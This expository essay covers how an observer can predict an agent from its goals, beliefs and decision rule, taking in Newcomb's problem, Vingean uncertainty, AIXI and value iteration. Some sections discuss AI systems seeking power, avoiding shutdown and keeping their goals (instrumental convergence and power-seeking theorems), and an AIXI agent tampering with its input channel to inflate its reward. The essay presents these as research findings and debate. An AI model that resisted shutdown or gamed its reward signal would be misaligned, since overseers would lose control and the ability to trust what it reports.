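Two agents with the same utility function and the same description of their situation can still act differently because they calculate expected utility differently. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the physicist William Newcomb first formulated it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick presented it in 1969.

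An agent sees a transparent box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already guessed what the agent will do. If the predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, that box contains the million. Otherwise it is empty.

The formula for expected utility weights each outcome by its probability "if the agent takes action a". An evidential decision theorist takes this to mean the probability of the outcome given the news that the agent has taken the action. Someone who takes one box has probably found the million, and someone who takes both has probably found an empty box. If each dollar is worth one unit of utility, the sums, as *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* sets them out, are:

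One box: (0.99 × 1,000,000) + (0.01 × 0) = 990,000

Two boxes: (0.99 × 1,000) + (0.01 × 1,001,000) = 11,000

A causal decision theorist considers only what the action would bring about. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and the agent can't change that now. If q is the probability that the million is there, taking one box has an expected value of $1,000,000q, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. A causal agent will therefore take both boxes, even though it wants money exactly as much as the evidential agent does.

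*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes another rule, under which the agent treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function and picks the output that would have the best results. An accurate predictor must have worked out the same function, much as two unconnected calculators give the same answer to the same sum. If the function's output is "one box", the predictor will probably have foreseen this and filled the box, so the agent takes one box.

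Evidential and functional agents come apart in another problem. Imagine that a lesion makes people love smoking and also usually gives them cancer, but that smoking itself is harmless. The evidential agent won't smoke, because smoking would be bad news about its health. The causal agent smokes, since abstaining would not remove the lesion. The functional agent also smokes, because the lesion, unlike Newcomb's predictor, does not work out what the agent will decide. An observer who saw an agent face both problems could therefore tell which of the three rules it was using. (Some philosophers defend versions of the evidential rule that smoke and take both boxes, so the observer would need to know the exact version.)

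The rules select the same action when everything correlated with an action is an effect of it, so the umbrella and paperclip machine examples did not require choosing a rule. The rules can select different actions when somebody else acts on a prediction of what the agent will do.

An observer can predict what an agent will do by knowing which decision rule it uses, without settling which rule is correct. But the dispute over the correct rule does matter for giving advice. In Newcomb's problem, an evidential and a causal adviser will give opposite answers about what would best serve an agent that wants money, even if they agree about every fact of the case. Defenders of the causal rule say that the problem rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor rewards people for what they choose, however they arrive at the choice. They admit that their own rule is incomplete,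 because nobody has a general method for working out what else would be different if a function had a different output.

### Working out what an agent believes

An observer who knows an agent's goal and decision rule can use the agent's behaviour to infer its beliefs. Brafman and Tennenholtz give a procedure for this in *Action Prediction Using a Mental-Level Model*. The observer first looks for beliefs that would make the agent's past actions the best ones available. The observer then updates those beliefs with anything the agent has since seen, and predicts that the agent will do whatever looks best given the updated beliefs.

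They illustrate the procedure with a robot looking for a can at one of three places, A, B or C. The robot can recognise the can from two metres away. Its utility is 30 minus the number of metres it travels, so a shorter route to the can scores higher. If the robot walks 11 metres to A and finds the can, it scores 19. If the can is not at A and the robot walks another 4 metres to find it at B, it scores 15.

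The observer sees the robot set off along a path that leads towards A and B. If the robot believed that the can was at A, it would head straight there. If it thought that all three places were possible, it would do better to go up the middle. The observer concludes that the robot believes the can is at A or B. When the robot gets close enough to see the can at B, the observer infers that it now believes the can is there and predicts that it will turn right, towards the can.

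The procedure needs an assumption about how the robot revises its beliefs. Brafman and Tennenholtz assume that the robot keeps every possibility it considered plausible that fits the new information, and drops the others. This assumption restricts the observer little, because they prove that if the observer can find suitable beliefs for the robot at the start, and again whenever the robot encounters something it had ruled out, then beliefs that change this way will also explain everything the robot does in between.

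The assumption does not determine what the robot will believe after such a surprise. Suppose there were a fourth place, D, and the robot found nothing at A or B. It might then believe that the can is at C, that it is at D, or that it could be at either. The observer would have to watch the robot move again to find out which.

This procedure works well for the robot because each belief about the can leads to a different path. It would not have worked for the medical AI, whose two possible world models led to the same choices until the blood pressure drug appeared. The observer must also be right about the goal. A robot that wanted to stay near a charging point by A might take the same path whatever it believed about the can.

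An experiment with people shows how an observer can confuse beliefs with goals, and how the observer might separate them. In *Simultaneously Modeling Humans' Preferences and their Beliefs about Others' Preferences* (Ficici and Pfeffer, 2008), 69 people played a game in which they traded coloured chips to reach a goal on a board. Two players each proposed a trade to a third, who could accept one offer or refuse both. A proposer who makes a generous offer may enjoy being generous, or may believe that the third player would refuse anything less.

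Ficici and Pfeffer show that, within their model, one can distinguish these explanations given enough different offers. If an offer is so attractive that the other player is certain to accept it, its value to the proposer depends only on the proposer's own preferences. When acceptance is in doubt, its value also depends on the proposer's beliefs about the other player.

They then compared several models on 536 actual offers. The best model allowed proposers to have mistaken beliefs about the other players, but it did only slightly better than one in which those beliefs were correct (p = 0.07, weak evidence of a real difference). A model in which proposers assumed everyone shared their preferences did worse than one that included no beliefs about other players. An observer who guesses an agent's beliefs badly may therefore do worse than one who ignores them.

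Even the best model left a lot unexplained. The probability it assigned to the offer a person actually made had a geometric mean of about 1.7%, compared with 0.7% for random guessing. Players typically had between forty and four hundred offers to choose from.

### Ties and options

Even an observer who knows all of this may be unable to predict which action the agent will take, because two actions can be equally good by its utility function. If the paperclip agent believes that machine B works with a probability of exactly 1/3, both machines are worth 10 paperclips to it. An adviser can recommend either machine, but to predict which one the agent will use, the observer must know how it breaks ties, for instance by taking the first machine on its list. The tie-breaking rule can matter a great deal to other people, since two ways of disposing of a factory's waste may lead to the same number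 of paperclips even though one of them poisons a river.

Leike and Hutter show that ties can extend to everything an agent does. For an AIXI with a fixed lifespan, they construct an "indifference" prior under which the agent believes that its actions have no effect on its observations or rewards during that lifespan. Every policy then has the same expected utility, so any behaviour is consistent with maximising it.

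The observer must also know which options the agent is comparing. In Brafman and Tennenholtz's model, the agent picks the best policy that its possible actions allow, so a mistake about those actions can make the prediction wrong. If the factory has a third machine that makes 40 paperclips every time, an observer who doesn't know about it will wrongly expect the agent to use A or B. If the observer knows about the machine but the agent doesn't, the observer will wrongly expect the agent to use it. An agent with limited computing power may also overlook options that it could have found with more time.

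An agent's beliefs about itself can also remove an option. The evidential rule evaluates an action by what the agent should expect given that it takes that action, which is undefined if the agent is certain that it won't. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have their evidential agent ignore any action to which it gives a probability of zero. If such an agent faces Newcomb's problem already certain that it will take both boxes, it takes both without ever calculating that it should expect $990,000 from taking only one.

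## Can an agent predict another that is more capable than itself?

An observer has difficulty predicting a more capable agent, even with full knowledge of its goal, beliefs and decision rule, because the agent's best action may be one the observer would never think of. Authors have the same difficulty with characters much cleverer than themselves. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence, but when he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge recalls this in a passage that opens Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*.

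Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who knew where Deep Blue would move could make the same moves and play at least as well. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not predict its moves unaided. The principle does not cover tic-tac-toe, where a person can learn the best move in every position.

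### Unpredictable moves, predictable results

Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win, and the better they made it, the more confident they could be that it would succeed. Arbital calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty, in which the observer becomes less sure of the agent's exact actions and more sure of their final outcome.

Both changes can happen at once with the two paperclip machines, A (10 paperclips for certain) and B (30 or none). An agent that shares the observer's belief that B has an even chance of working will use B. The observer is certain of this choice, but gives the agent only an even chance of making any paperclips. Suppose a more capable agent can tell by examining B whether it will work. This agent will use B if it works and A if it doesn't. The observer no longer knows which machine the agent will use, but knows the agent will make at least 10 paperclips,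 and should expect 20 on average instead of 15.

*Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict any of the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive, even without knowing where in the city the journey starts. This prediction depends on believing that your friend wants you to catch the flight, knows the city, and plans well enough to get you there.

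Yudkowsky found this situation remarkable. A reader replied that every thermostat creates it. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather. The temperature stays the same because the heating compensates for changes in the weather. This explanation seems right, and it also applies to the driver, who will take another road if one is closed. The thermostat example shows why the observer must know something about the agent's abilities, since a thermostat connected only to a heater can't keep a room at 20°C in a heatwave.

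A belief about an agent's skill can change the predicted result without changing any predicted move. Yudkowsky, a weak chess player, would guess the same move for Kasparov as for a lesser grandmaster in any given position, because he can only look for the best move himself. But he would still expect Kasparov to beat the other grandmaster.

Arbital takes this further with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. On each turn, you give a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using those probabilities. Your predictions for the next move are therefore the same for both players. But if Deep Blue makes a move you thought very unlikely, you should expect to lose sooner, because it must have rated that move above the one you expected. A very unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder, since it was picked at random.

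Your probabilities for the next move therefore leave out your knowledge that Deep Blue picks its moves to win. This is possible only because you can't work out everything that follows from your beliefs. With enough computing power, you could trace the likely course of the whole game from your probabilities for each position.

Designers of very capable machines have to rely on this kind of knowledge. An AI that builds a successor more intelligent than itself must approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do. Deep Blue's programmers didn't know exactly what moves it would make, but they could see how it searched through possible games, and concluded from this that it was trying to win and would be good at it.

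### A lower bound on the agent's plan

An observer can sometimes put a number on how well a more capable agent will do. Suppose the observer has thought of three plans, with expected outputs of 10, 25 and 40 paperclips. The agent has the same goal, beliefs and options, and always finds a plan at least as good as any the observer can find. Its plan must then be worth at least 40:

EU(agent's plan) ≥ max EU(plans the observer has found) = 40

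The observer can rule out the plans worth 10 and 25, but can't conclude that the agent will use the plan worth 40, because the agent may have found a better one.

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent instrumentally efficient relative to you if its strategy always does at least as well, by its own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of. If someone claims that such an agent would make paperclips by strategy X, but you can see that strategy Y would make more, the right reply is that the agent won't use X. If it uses X anyway, either Y has a flaw you missed or X is better than you thought.

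The bound applies to the expected number of paperclips, and the actual number may be lower. A plan with a 1% chance of making 5,000 paperclips and a 99% chance of making none is worth 50 on average. An agent that counts every paperclip equally would prefer it to the plan worth 40, and would then probably make no paperclips.

For an all-or-nothing goal, the bound is a minimum probability that the agent will succeed. If catching the flight counts as 1 and missing it as 0, the expected utility of a route is the probability that it gets you there in time. If you could find a route with a 95% chance of success, a friend who shares your beliefs and plans at least as well will find one with at least a 95% chance.

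The bound can fail when the agent and the observer have different beliefs. The agent that distrusts machine B and uses A has done at least as well, by its own beliefs, as any plan the observer can suggest, but it has fallen 5 paperclips short by the observer's beliefs. Better planning would not help it. The AIXI agent with a dogmatic prior planned perfectly and still predicted fewer digits correctly than random guessing would have.

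However, the agent that examined machine B also had different beliefs from the observer, and it did better than the bound. It knew everything the observer knew about the machines, as well as whether B would work. An observer who wants to apply the bound using their own beliefs therefore needs a reason to think the agent's beliefs are at least as good as theirs.

Arbital also describes epistemic efficiency, a condition under which you can't predict the direction of an agent's errors. Even a superintelligence may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains. But you shouldn't expect to know in advance that its estimate will be 10% too high, because it could find the same error and correct it.

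Few real agents meet these conditions. According to Arbital, instrumentally efficient agents are unknown outside very limited domains. Even chess programs far stronger than any human could still make real mistakes, although an ordinary player should assume that their apparent mistakes are clever moves. Companies fall well short of instrumental efficiency. For example, a company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive, because many investors had thought for years that keeping the executive was a mistake.

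A commenter on that article objected that few arguments about superintelligence require a machine that is better than people at everything. Most discussions concern systems that are better in some ways and worse in others. The observer can apply the bound to such a system only in areas where the system plans at least as well as the observer. A machine that designs brilliant factories might still choose a worse way to negotiate with the steel supplier than the observer would.

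### Aims that serve many goals

An observer who does not know an agent's final goal may still infer something about its plans. In an example from Arbital, people find a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. They could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently, even without knowing what the aliens wanted it for.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, from 2012, generalizes this idea. The thesis is that some intermediate aims would be useful to an agent across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The usual candidates are staying in existence, keeping one's present desires, improving oneself and acquiring resources. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had already suggested in 2008 that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power.

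Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent acts in a Markov decision process, a model with a finite number of states in which the agent's actions determine the probability of moving from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to each state. The agent follows an optimal policy, so it never makes a planning mistake.

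They define the power of a state as roughly how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. After shutdown, an agent stays in one state forever and gets an average reward of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states to stay in will pick the better one, and the larger of two such random numbers averages 2/3, so a state that offers this choice has more power than shutdown.

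This average depends on which reward functions the observer considers likely. To avoid assuming which are likely, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and shuffle its numbers among the states. They prove that if the environment has certain symmetries, seeking power is optimal for at least half of the shuffled versions.

For example, suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or go to one of three other states and stay there, and it cares only about its long-run average reward. It will choose the state with the highest reward. If we shuffle four different rewards among the four states, shutdown gets the highest in a quarter of the arrangements, so avoiding shutdown is best in the other three-quarters. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves that this fraction is at least three-quarters in a toy environment with four such states. It also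 proves that more symmetries make the tendency stronger, and suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

These are proportions of possible reward functions, which need not match the probability that a real machine will seek power, because engineers do not choose goals at random. If an observer knows that a machine values being switched off, it does not matter that most other goals favour staying on. Turner and colleagues note that a reward function that rewards only shutdown gives the shutdown state the most power. Their theorem is therefore most useful to an observer who knows the environment well and almost nothing about the goal. They leave extending the theory from optimal policies to the policies that real systems learn for future work.

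Bostrom's thesis also moves from what would help an agent to what the agent will probably do. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, argues that we may have reason to treat these as separate claims. A million dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but most people will not rob a bank, because they would probably be caught. To predict that an agent will seek some kind of power, an observer must also know the downsides of seeking it and what else the agent could do. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises related doubts about what it means for an action to "promote" a goal and whether existing accounts of this support the alarming versions of the thesis.

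In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the thesis by supposing that an agent's desires are chosen at random. Gallow finds that rational choice would still be biased towards options that leave less to chance. This could arise when, for example, an agent can choose outcome X, outcome Y or a coin toss between them, because the coin toss can never be worth more than the better of X and Y, whatever the agent wants. Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's present desires, as Bostrom expected. But these biases only make some choices more likely. The agent may still choose differently, and an agent that leaves less to chance need not take anything from anyone.

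Some philosophers dispute even the claim about keeping one's desires. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it and so is not failing to pursue something it wants. This may be right about what rationality requires, but an observer can still predict that many agents will keep their goals, because they will judge any change by their present goals, as in Häggström's reply to Müller and Cannon.

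### Computing power and capability

Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves in their heads, but they could have run a second copy of the program. A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* pointed out that a person could work through the program's calculations on paper, though this would take impractically long. That person would predict every move correctly without understanding chess strategy. The article allows for this by saying that the programmers cannot predict the moves "without machine aid".

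The time hierarchy theorem, a result in the theory of computation, gives some support to the idea that predicting an agent must take as much computing power as the agent uses. It implies that no program can simulate every program that takes n² steps on an input of length n while using significantly fewer than n² steps.

Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, replies that this does not stop one agent, Alice, from predicting another, Bob. Alice only needs a bit more computing power than Bob has. A program that takes n^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that takes n² steps. If n is a million, the first number is only about 0.14% larger than the second. (The result describes how the number of steps grows as inputs get longer, so the extra cost of simulating a particular program could be greater.)

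To predict Bob, Alice only needs to be as good as he is at running his program. Bob may be a brilliant chess player because he has a better method, and Alice can use a copy of that method even if she couldn't have invented it. But she may be unable to predict him if he uses a million times as much computing power as she has. The theorem then rules out any general shortcut for simulating every possible Bob, although some Bobs may be easy to predict. For example, one might calculate for a year and always end up using machine A.

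Aaronson is more interested in whether Alice could get the information she needs to predict Bob. She could copy a computer program exactly, but he considers it an open question whether physics would let anyone learn enough about a living brain to predict its choices. Alice must also keep her prediction from Bob, who could otherwise defy it.

Without a copy, Alice has to model Bob from what she sees him do, and her model may be too simple. *more on predicting agents* gives the example of an agent that acts according to a polynomial, a formula built from powers of a number. Suppose Bob responds to 1, 2 and 3 with their squares, 1, 4 and 9, but Alice can only fit straight lines. After seeing his first two responses, she will predict 7 for the third. A faster computer will not correct her prediction unless she also considers curves.

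### Is a superintelligence unpredictable?

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the stronger claim that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the particular actions of a superintelligence, even if they know its final goals. His proof is that a person who could accurately predict its decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats the proof.

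At most, this proves that no person can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. Some may be easy to predict. If the only options are machine A, which is certain to make 10 paperclips, and machine B, which is certain to make 30, a child can predict, without being superintelligent, that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser will use B.

The proof also overlooks machine aid. Someone with a copy of the program and a fast enough computer could predict its decisions and remain an ordinary person. Yampolskiy could reply that the person and the computer together are as smart as the superintelligence. That seems reasonable, but his conclusion would then apply only to people without such a computer. He supports his claim with Stephen Wolfram's principle that one cannot predict the complex behaviour of some programs without running them, which doesn't rule out running them. (He also cites undecidability,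 a limit on what any program can work out about all other programs.)

A commenter on *more on predicting agents* raises a different problem. Suppose Alice favours teamwork and Bob prefers to work alone. Each can predict what the other will do but thinks their own strategy is better. If Bob's strategy is better, Alice could copy it but won't, because she doesn't recognise that it is better. So being able to predict an agent's decisions is not quite the same as being as smart as the agent.

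An unpredictable agent is not necessarily smart. Nobody can predict the output of a good random number generator, and Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes an AI that surprises people only because it searches among options that humans find hard to think about. Such an AI could be less competent than a human overall.

Yampolskiy accepts that people can predict a superintelligence better than chance, and that the developers of game-playing programs knew their programs would try to win. He worries about what an agent might do on the way to its goal. He argues that there are endless ways to reach any desirable result and that most of them are unsafe. A friend who gets you to the airport on time might run every red light. Knowing the friend's goal lets you predict the arrival, but not whether the friend will run red lights, unless the friend's utility function also includes obeying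 the law.

He concludes that AI can never be 100% safe. But an inability to predict an agent's exact actions is not enough to show this, because an observer can sometimes rule out a class of actions without knowing which action the agent will take. For example, nobody can predict every move of a strong chess program, but its programmers can make sure that all its moves are legal.

Outside a game, the observer has to rely on the laws of nature to rule out outcomes. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that chemistry is so well understood that even an arbitrarily smart agent could not turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Limits like this can set an upper bound on the value of an agent's plan, and the observer's own best plan sets a lower bound. If a factory has enough steel for 500 paperclips and no way to get more, the agent in the earlier example will have a plan worth between 40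 and 500.

The ceiling on what a more capable agent can do is only as reliable as the observer's knowledge of what is possible. Yampolskiy also quotes the opposing argument that people in the tenth century could not have foreseen what people in the twentieth could do, and that we have no special reason to think we know the true laws of the universe. Human psychology is especially uncertain because it is complicated and new ways of exploiting it have often surprised people. For example, locking steel in a warehouse may not keep it from an agent that can persuade the guard to open the door.

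## Can the inference be written as a program?

A computer can compare actions by their expected utility, as the observer in the paperclip examples did, and its user can switch to another goal by changing one part of the program. But real situations have far too many possible futures for a computer to list, so it helps to start with a machine that has unlimited computing power and then see what a real one can do.

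### AIXI's formula

AIXI, the ideal agent on which Armstrong modeled his designer, is the best-known attempt at the unlimited case. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes it as taking turns with its environment. On turn k it outputs an action aₖ and then receives an input xₖ. Part of the input is an observation, such as a camera image, and part is a number called the reward, r(xₖ). If AIXI will run for m turns, it chooses its action on turn k with this formula:

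aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(xₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(xₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(xₘ) [r(xₖ) + … + r(xₘ)] · ξ(x₁…xₘ | a₁…aₘ)

The round brackets after argmax, max and Σ show what each one ranges over. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last term, ξ (the Greek letter xi), measures how plausible a sequence of inputs is if AIXI takes a certain sequence of actions:

ξ(x₁…xₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over all programs q that turn the actions a₁…aₘ into the inputs x₁…xₘ

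Each program q is a complete theory of how the environment works, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. Every extra bit halves a program's weight, so AIXI favours simple theories. The sum excludes programs that would have produced different inputs from the ones AIXI has received.

The square brackets contain the total reward AIXI would get from now on. To their left, weighted sums over the possible next inputs alternate with choices of the best action in each case, as in Hibbard's calculation. The argmax at the far left gives the action to take now.

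Suppose only two programs fit what AIXI has seen. A 10-bit program describes a world where machine B is broken, and a 12-bit program describes one where B works. The longer program has a quarter of the weight of the shorter one, so AIXI gives B a 0.2 probability of working. If AIXI has three days left and gets one unit of reward per paperclip, it faces the same choice as the agent that could use one machine each day. Trying B first has an expected reward of 34, compared with 30 for using A throughout, so AIXI tries B.

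The goal appears only in the square brackets. If the reward counted staples instead, AIXI would use the same beliefs and search to pursue staples.

The formula gives the best action by AIXI's own beliefs, which may still turn out badly. Hutter describes two worlds in which the first action permanently leads to heaven or hell, and the action that leads to heaven in one leads to hell in the other, so whatever an agent does first, it fails completely in one of them. Hutter also reports a proof that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter later showed that, across all computable environments, the same is true of every policy, so the proof does not distinguish AIXI from other policies.

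### Why no computer can run AIXI

In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Leike and Hutter prove that no program can compute AIXI's choices. If such a program existed, someone could write an environment that contains a copy of it. On each turn, this environment would use the copy to compute AIXI's next choice. It would give no reward as long as the agent made that choice, and would give the maximum reward forever once the agent did anything else.

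AIXI gives every computable environment some weight from the start, so it gives this one some weight w. As it keeps receiving zero reward, AIXI learns to expect almost nothing from carrying on, and eventually less than w. Doing something different would be worth at least w, so AIXI should do that. But the environment rewards only actions that AIXI would not take, so AIXI can never earn the reward. This is a contradiction, so the program can't exist.

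Some things that no program can compute exactly can still be approximated by an "anytime" program. The user can stop it at any moment and get a provisional answer, which will be close to correct if the program has run long enough, though the user can't tell how long that is. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI, as originally defined, doesn't have even an anytime program.

Ties are one reason. Calculating the values of machines A and B to enough decimal places will eventually reveal any difference between them, but no number of decimal places can prove that they are equal.

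The other reason is that the original definition counts only rewards in futures that go on forever. Suppose one action earns a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another earns a tiny reward and the world continues with no further rewards. An agent maximizing reward would take the first action, but AIXI, as originally defined, takes the second. Leike and Hutter show that an anytime program does exist for an agent that also counts rewards in futures that end and accepts any policy whose value is within a small margin of the best.

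Hutter designed AIXItl as a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. It considers only candidate programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps of computation per turn. Each candidate outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. AIXItl first checks every possible proof up to a fixed length and keeps only the candidates proven never to overestimate their reward. On each turn, it runs all the remaining candidates and takes the action with the highest estimate.

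There are about 2^l programs of length l, so each turn takes on the order of t · 2^l steps. If l is 100 bits, roughly the length of a twelve-letter word, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs. A computer that could run a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years per turn. Checking the proofs at the start takes far longer, because proofs are usually much longer than the programs they are about.

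Hutter proves that AIXItl's estimates are at least as high as those of any candidate within the limits that has a short enough proof. A program that makes excellent choices but lacks proven estimates may lose to a worse one. AIXItl is therefore useful mainly as evidence that the problem has a computable solution, if any program can solve it.

Looser approximations have had more practical success. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) reports that one learned to play tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

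### Goals about the world

AIXI maximises a number that arrives in its input. Someone who wants paperclips has to arrange for the number to go up when there are more paperclips, and AIXI might find an easier way to raise it. The online post *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* describes how AIXI, given the chance, would tamper with its input channel so that it observed good things, instead of making good things happen.

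Several researchers have tried to replace the reward with a utility function. In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch proposed one that applies to the whole sequence of actions and observations. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) work out the mathematics for a wide class of such functions. They prove that an optimal policy exists if the function is continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future make little difference to total utility.

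Wyeth and Hutter also had to decide how to value a history that breaks off, because some of the programs in AIXI's sum stop producing inputs. Suppose one action gives a reward of 2 per turn but has a 1/2 chance each turn of ending the history before the reward arrives, and another safely gives 1. If the first turn's reward counts at half its value, the next at a quarter, and so on, always taking the risky action is worth 2/3 and always taking the safe one is worth 1. This calculation treats an ending as death, with no reward afterwards. Another interpretation is that the program has only stopped making predictions, so the agent doesn't know what comes next. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that such endings usually amount to death.

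A utility function over histories does not by itself solve the tampering problem. If the function counts the paperclips in the camera image, the agent can raise its utility by holding a photograph of paperclips in front of the camera. To prevent this, the function would have to compute the actual number of paperclips from the history. Hibbard argues for "model-based" utility functions, which apply to the agent's model of the environment, to avoid this kind of self-delusion.

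However, the agent may replace its model as it learns. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model that may not include atoms, and it can no longer use its goal to tell which states are better. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is an agent's model of what exists. Standard AIXI avoids the crisis because its reward is part of its input, which stays the same whatever model it uses.

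De Blanc proposes translating the states of the new model into states of the old one. The translation gives the probability that each new state corresponds to each old state, and a new state's utility is the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by these probabilities. A program searches for a translation that lets each model approximate the other's predictions. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting the effect of an action there, and translating the result back should give about the same answer as the new model. The same should hold in the other direction, and both models should predict similar observations.

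He tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four locations, then discovers it has five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. The best translation from ten runs matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and the location next to each end to its old counterpart. It split the new middle location about equally between the two old inner ones. The right-hand end therefore kept a utility of 1 and everywhere else had 0, which is the desired result.

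If the agent had instead wanted to stand in the second location from the left, the same translation would give the new middle location a utility of about 0.5, and nothing in the original goal shows whether this is right. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models.

A program that reasons about other agents can face this problem even if no agent changes its mind about physics. Its user may state the goal in terms of atoms, paperclips or happiness, and the program must find these things in its own model before it can compare plans.

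### Planning in a known world

The calculation is much easier if the program already has a model of how the environment works. If the environment also has a manageable number of states and the agent can always see which one it is in, the program can use a method called value iteration.

Suppose a machine is either fresh or worn. A fresh machine makes 10 paperclips in a day and is worn afterwards. A worn machine makes 2 and stays worn. The agent can instead spend a day servicing the machine, which makes no paperclips but leaves it fresh. Each day's paperclips count 0.9 times as much as those made the day before.

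The program starts by giving both states a value of 0. For each action in each state, it adds the paperclips made that day to 0.9 times the current value of the next state. It keeps the largest total for each state as that state's new value, and repeats the process until the values settle.

| Sweep | Value of a fresh machine | Worn: run it | Worn: service it | Better action if worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
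| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0 | Run |
| 2 | 11.8 | 3.8 | 9 | Service |
| 3 | 18.1 | 10.1 | 10.6 | Service |
| Settled | 52.6 | 44.6 | 47.4 | Service |

The first sweep covers only one day, so running the worn machine appears best. Later sweeps include the benefit of having a fresh machine afterwards. Each sweep removes at least a tenth of the remaining error, and after 82 sweeps both values are within 0.01 of the right answer.

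The program works for any other goal that assigns numbers to the same states and actions. If the agent wanted only to run the machine on as many days as possible, the user would enter 1 for each day of running and 0 for each day of servicing, and the program would find that the agent should never service the machine.

The time this takes grows moderately with the number of states, but the number of states can grow very quickly. For example, thirty machines that are each fresh or worn have more than a billion possible joint states.

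Planning is harder if the agent can't see everything that matters. Suppose nobody can tell whether the machine is worn, and each day's output, high or low, is only a rough clue. After 30 days there are over a billion possible records of high and low days, and a policy must give an action for each one.

Leike and Hutter cite earlier results on how hard it is to plan with hidden states. Over a limited number of turns, deciding whether any policy has an expected value above a given threshold is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Nobody knows a fast method for such problems. Over an unlimited future, planning with hidden states is undecidable in general, so no program can give the right answer in every case.

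These results describe the hardest cases, and a program can do better if it only has to find a nearly optimal policy. Leike and Hutter prove that if the environment is known and computable, and the agent discounts the future in a computable way, some program will find a policy within any chosen margin of the best. The program can ignore rewards after a certain turn because they make too little difference. With a discount factor of 0.9, everything after the first 51 turns makes up less than half a percent of the total possible reward. However, with two actions and two possible observations per turn, 51 turns can unfold in about 5 × 10³⁰ ways, so a program that checked them all would never finish in practice.

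### What Rice's theorem rules out

A program could predict an agent by examining the agent's code instead of reasoning from its goal, but no program can do this correctly for every agent. Suppose a program could always determine from an agent's code whether the agent will ever use machine B. For any program X, we could write an agent that runs X first and then uses machine B if X finishes. We could then use the prediction for that agent to determine whether X ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every X.

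Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this to other questions about what programs do. No program can answer such a question correctly in every case unless the answer is the same for all programs. Yampolskiy cites this kind of undecidability in arguing that a superintelligence would be unpredictable.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but it doesn't prevent anyone from predicting a particular agent that they know will halt. If a factory's control program always picks a machine within a second, an observer can give a copy of it the same inputs, wait a second and see which machine it picks. Engineers can also build in a time limit to make sure an agent halts. A predictor that may answer "don't know" can be right whenever it makes a prediction.

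Questions about an unlimited future remain difficult even for an agent that always makes its daily choice on time. Suppose an agent runs one more step of program X each day, and uses machine A until the day X finishes, when it switches to B. An observer can easily find out what the agent will do on any given day. But no method can determine, for every X, whether the agent will ever use B.

### Agents that make mistakes

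Value iteration finds what a perfect planner would do. To predict an agent that sometimes picks a worse option, a program can use the softmax rule, under which better options are more likely but not certain:

P(a) = exp(β · EU(a)) / Σ exp(β · EU(a′))

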